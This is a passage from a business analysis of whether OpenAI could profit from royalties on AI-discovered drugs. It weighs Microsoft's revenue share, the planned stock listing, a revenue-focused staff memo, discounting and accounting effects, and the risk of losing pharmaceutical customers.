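Microsoft, an early backer of OpenAI, may have a claim on part of any royalty. Under their original agreement, OpenAI owed Microsoft 20% of its revenue. The Information calculates that this could have come to $135 billion through 2030 if OpenAI had met its long-term goals. New terms agreed in 2026 reduced the possible total to about $38 billion.

The contract's definition of revenue doesn't appear to be public, so it's unclear whether a drug royalty would count. This matters less because a drug that entered trials in 2027 would typically start earning royalties around 2037, long after the period those totals cover.

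The definition of revenue would matter more if OpenAI took cash early. If it sold a group of royalties to an investor for $50 million in 2029 and the sale counted as revenue, Microsoft's 20% share would be $10 million. OpenAI might still owe nothing extra if the $38 billion is a ceiling on its total payments. A fifth of the revenue it expects for 2026 and 2027 is $28 billion, so payments on its ordinary sales could reach such a ceiling in 2028. Companies usually report a profit on shares in another business as an investment gain rather than as revenue, so Microsoft is less likely to get part of any profit on OpenAI's stake in Chai.

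### The stock-market listing

OpenAI's plans to list its shares make a ten-year wait harder to justify. In January, Friar said a listing was "a question of when", as Estrada (2026) reports in *There’s a ‘mismatch’ between AI’s abilities and the value companies are capturing*. OpenAI's most recent share sale at the time had valued it at about $500 billion. It later planned to list in 2026 but has postponed the listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

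On 3 December Brockman told staff in a memo that OpenAI's main measure of success would be "time-discounted revenue". He instructed them to consider how a project will affect revenue before they begin it, and to plan about six months ahead instead of two years, according to *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026). He said OpenAI would still make some long-term bets, and gave AI drug development as an example.

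This is good evidence that OpenAI remains committed to drug discovery, but not that it wants royalties. Brockman may have been thinking of GPT-Rosalind and the software from Orchestra Bio, which can earn ordinary fees.

Time-discounted revenue is future income reduced to account for the wait, much as in the earlier royalty calculation. By that measure, tokens that OpenAI sells this month for $50 million are worth $50 million. If it exchanged them for a 3% royalty on one average drug entering trials, they would be worth about $4 million after allowing for the risk of failure. The royalty would also be worse when measured by profit, because the computing costs OpenAI the same in both cases.

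The six-month planning period is a stricter test than discounting. At 10% a year, discounting takes about 5% off a payment due in six months and 61% off one due in ten years, so a large enough payment in 2036 could still be worth waiting for. A six-month limit would exclude every drug royalty, however large, unless OpenAI made an exception.

Shareholders would also see the costs of a royalty deal long before the income. OpenAI would normally record computing costs when it ran the models, but US accounting rules generally let a company record a royalty on sales only once the sales take place. A project that cost OpenAI $1 billion in 2027 would raise the cash it expects to use that year by 2.5% without adding to that year's revenue.

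Investors would hardly notice a $50 million project, though some might like it. A company listing its shares could describe rights in twenty possible medicines as a source of future growth. But investors who want drug royalties can already buy shares in Royalty Pharma, which has far more experience judging drugs.

### What OpenAI could gain or lose

Most projects would pay OpenAI no royalty, but a successful drug could pay far more than any subscription. In the earlier example, ten scientists spent $225,000 on GPT-6 Rosalind over three years. If their work produced a drug with sales of $3 billion a year, a 3% royalty would pay OpenAI $90 million a year, or 400 times the three-year token bill, until the royalty ended.

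A royalty would also protect OpenAI from falling token prices, which it has to keep cutting to compete. By the time a drug discovered in 2026 goes on sale, the tokens used to discover it would probably cost very little, but the royalty rate in the contract will be the same.

Friar's point about incentives is partly right. A supplier that charges by the token earns more if its model needs ten attempts than if it needs two, whereas a supplier paid by royalty wants the best drug for the fewest tokens. But customers can already leave a supplier whose model wastes tokens. And after signing a royalty contract, OpenAI would have to keep choosing between running the drug project and selling the same computing to someone who would pay immediately. Brockman favours selling it in his memo, where he wrote that greater efficiency would let OpenAI "put compute to revenue-generating purposes" (quoted in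 Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears*).

The choice is easier when OpenAI has spare computing capacity. Friar acknowledged in January that capacity sometimes grows ahead of usage, and two months of flat revenue may have left some of it idle. If a job with a list price of $50 million cost OpenAI only $5 million in electricity and other extra expenses, OpenAI would need two average drug candidates, instead of 13, to recover its money. It could run such work at quiet times and pause it when paying customers needed the machines. That arrangement would suit long searches for molecules, which can usually wait a few hours, but OpenAI couldn't promise a drug company a fixed completion date.

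Royalty deals would take up managers' time as well as computing power. OpenAI would need people to assess trials, negotiate over patents and check drug sales for many years. It has reorganised its management nearly six times in 2026, according to Ifeng's *万亿IPO前夜的OpenAI* (2026), and Altman has asked staff to cut back on side projects and concentrate on ChatGPT and on competing with Anthropic for business customers. A drug royalty business looks much like a side project, unless OpenAI gives it to a separate team with its own budget.

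The risk to existing sales may be more serious. Business customers provide about half of OpenAI's revenue, roughly $5 billion in the third quarter. Drug companies account for only part of that, but one could move its work to Claude or Gemini if it thought OpenAI had a financial interest in a competitor's medicine. Losing a customer that paid $21 million a year would cancel out a 3% royalty on a drug with $700 million in yearly sales, and the loss would begin about ten years before the first royalty payment.
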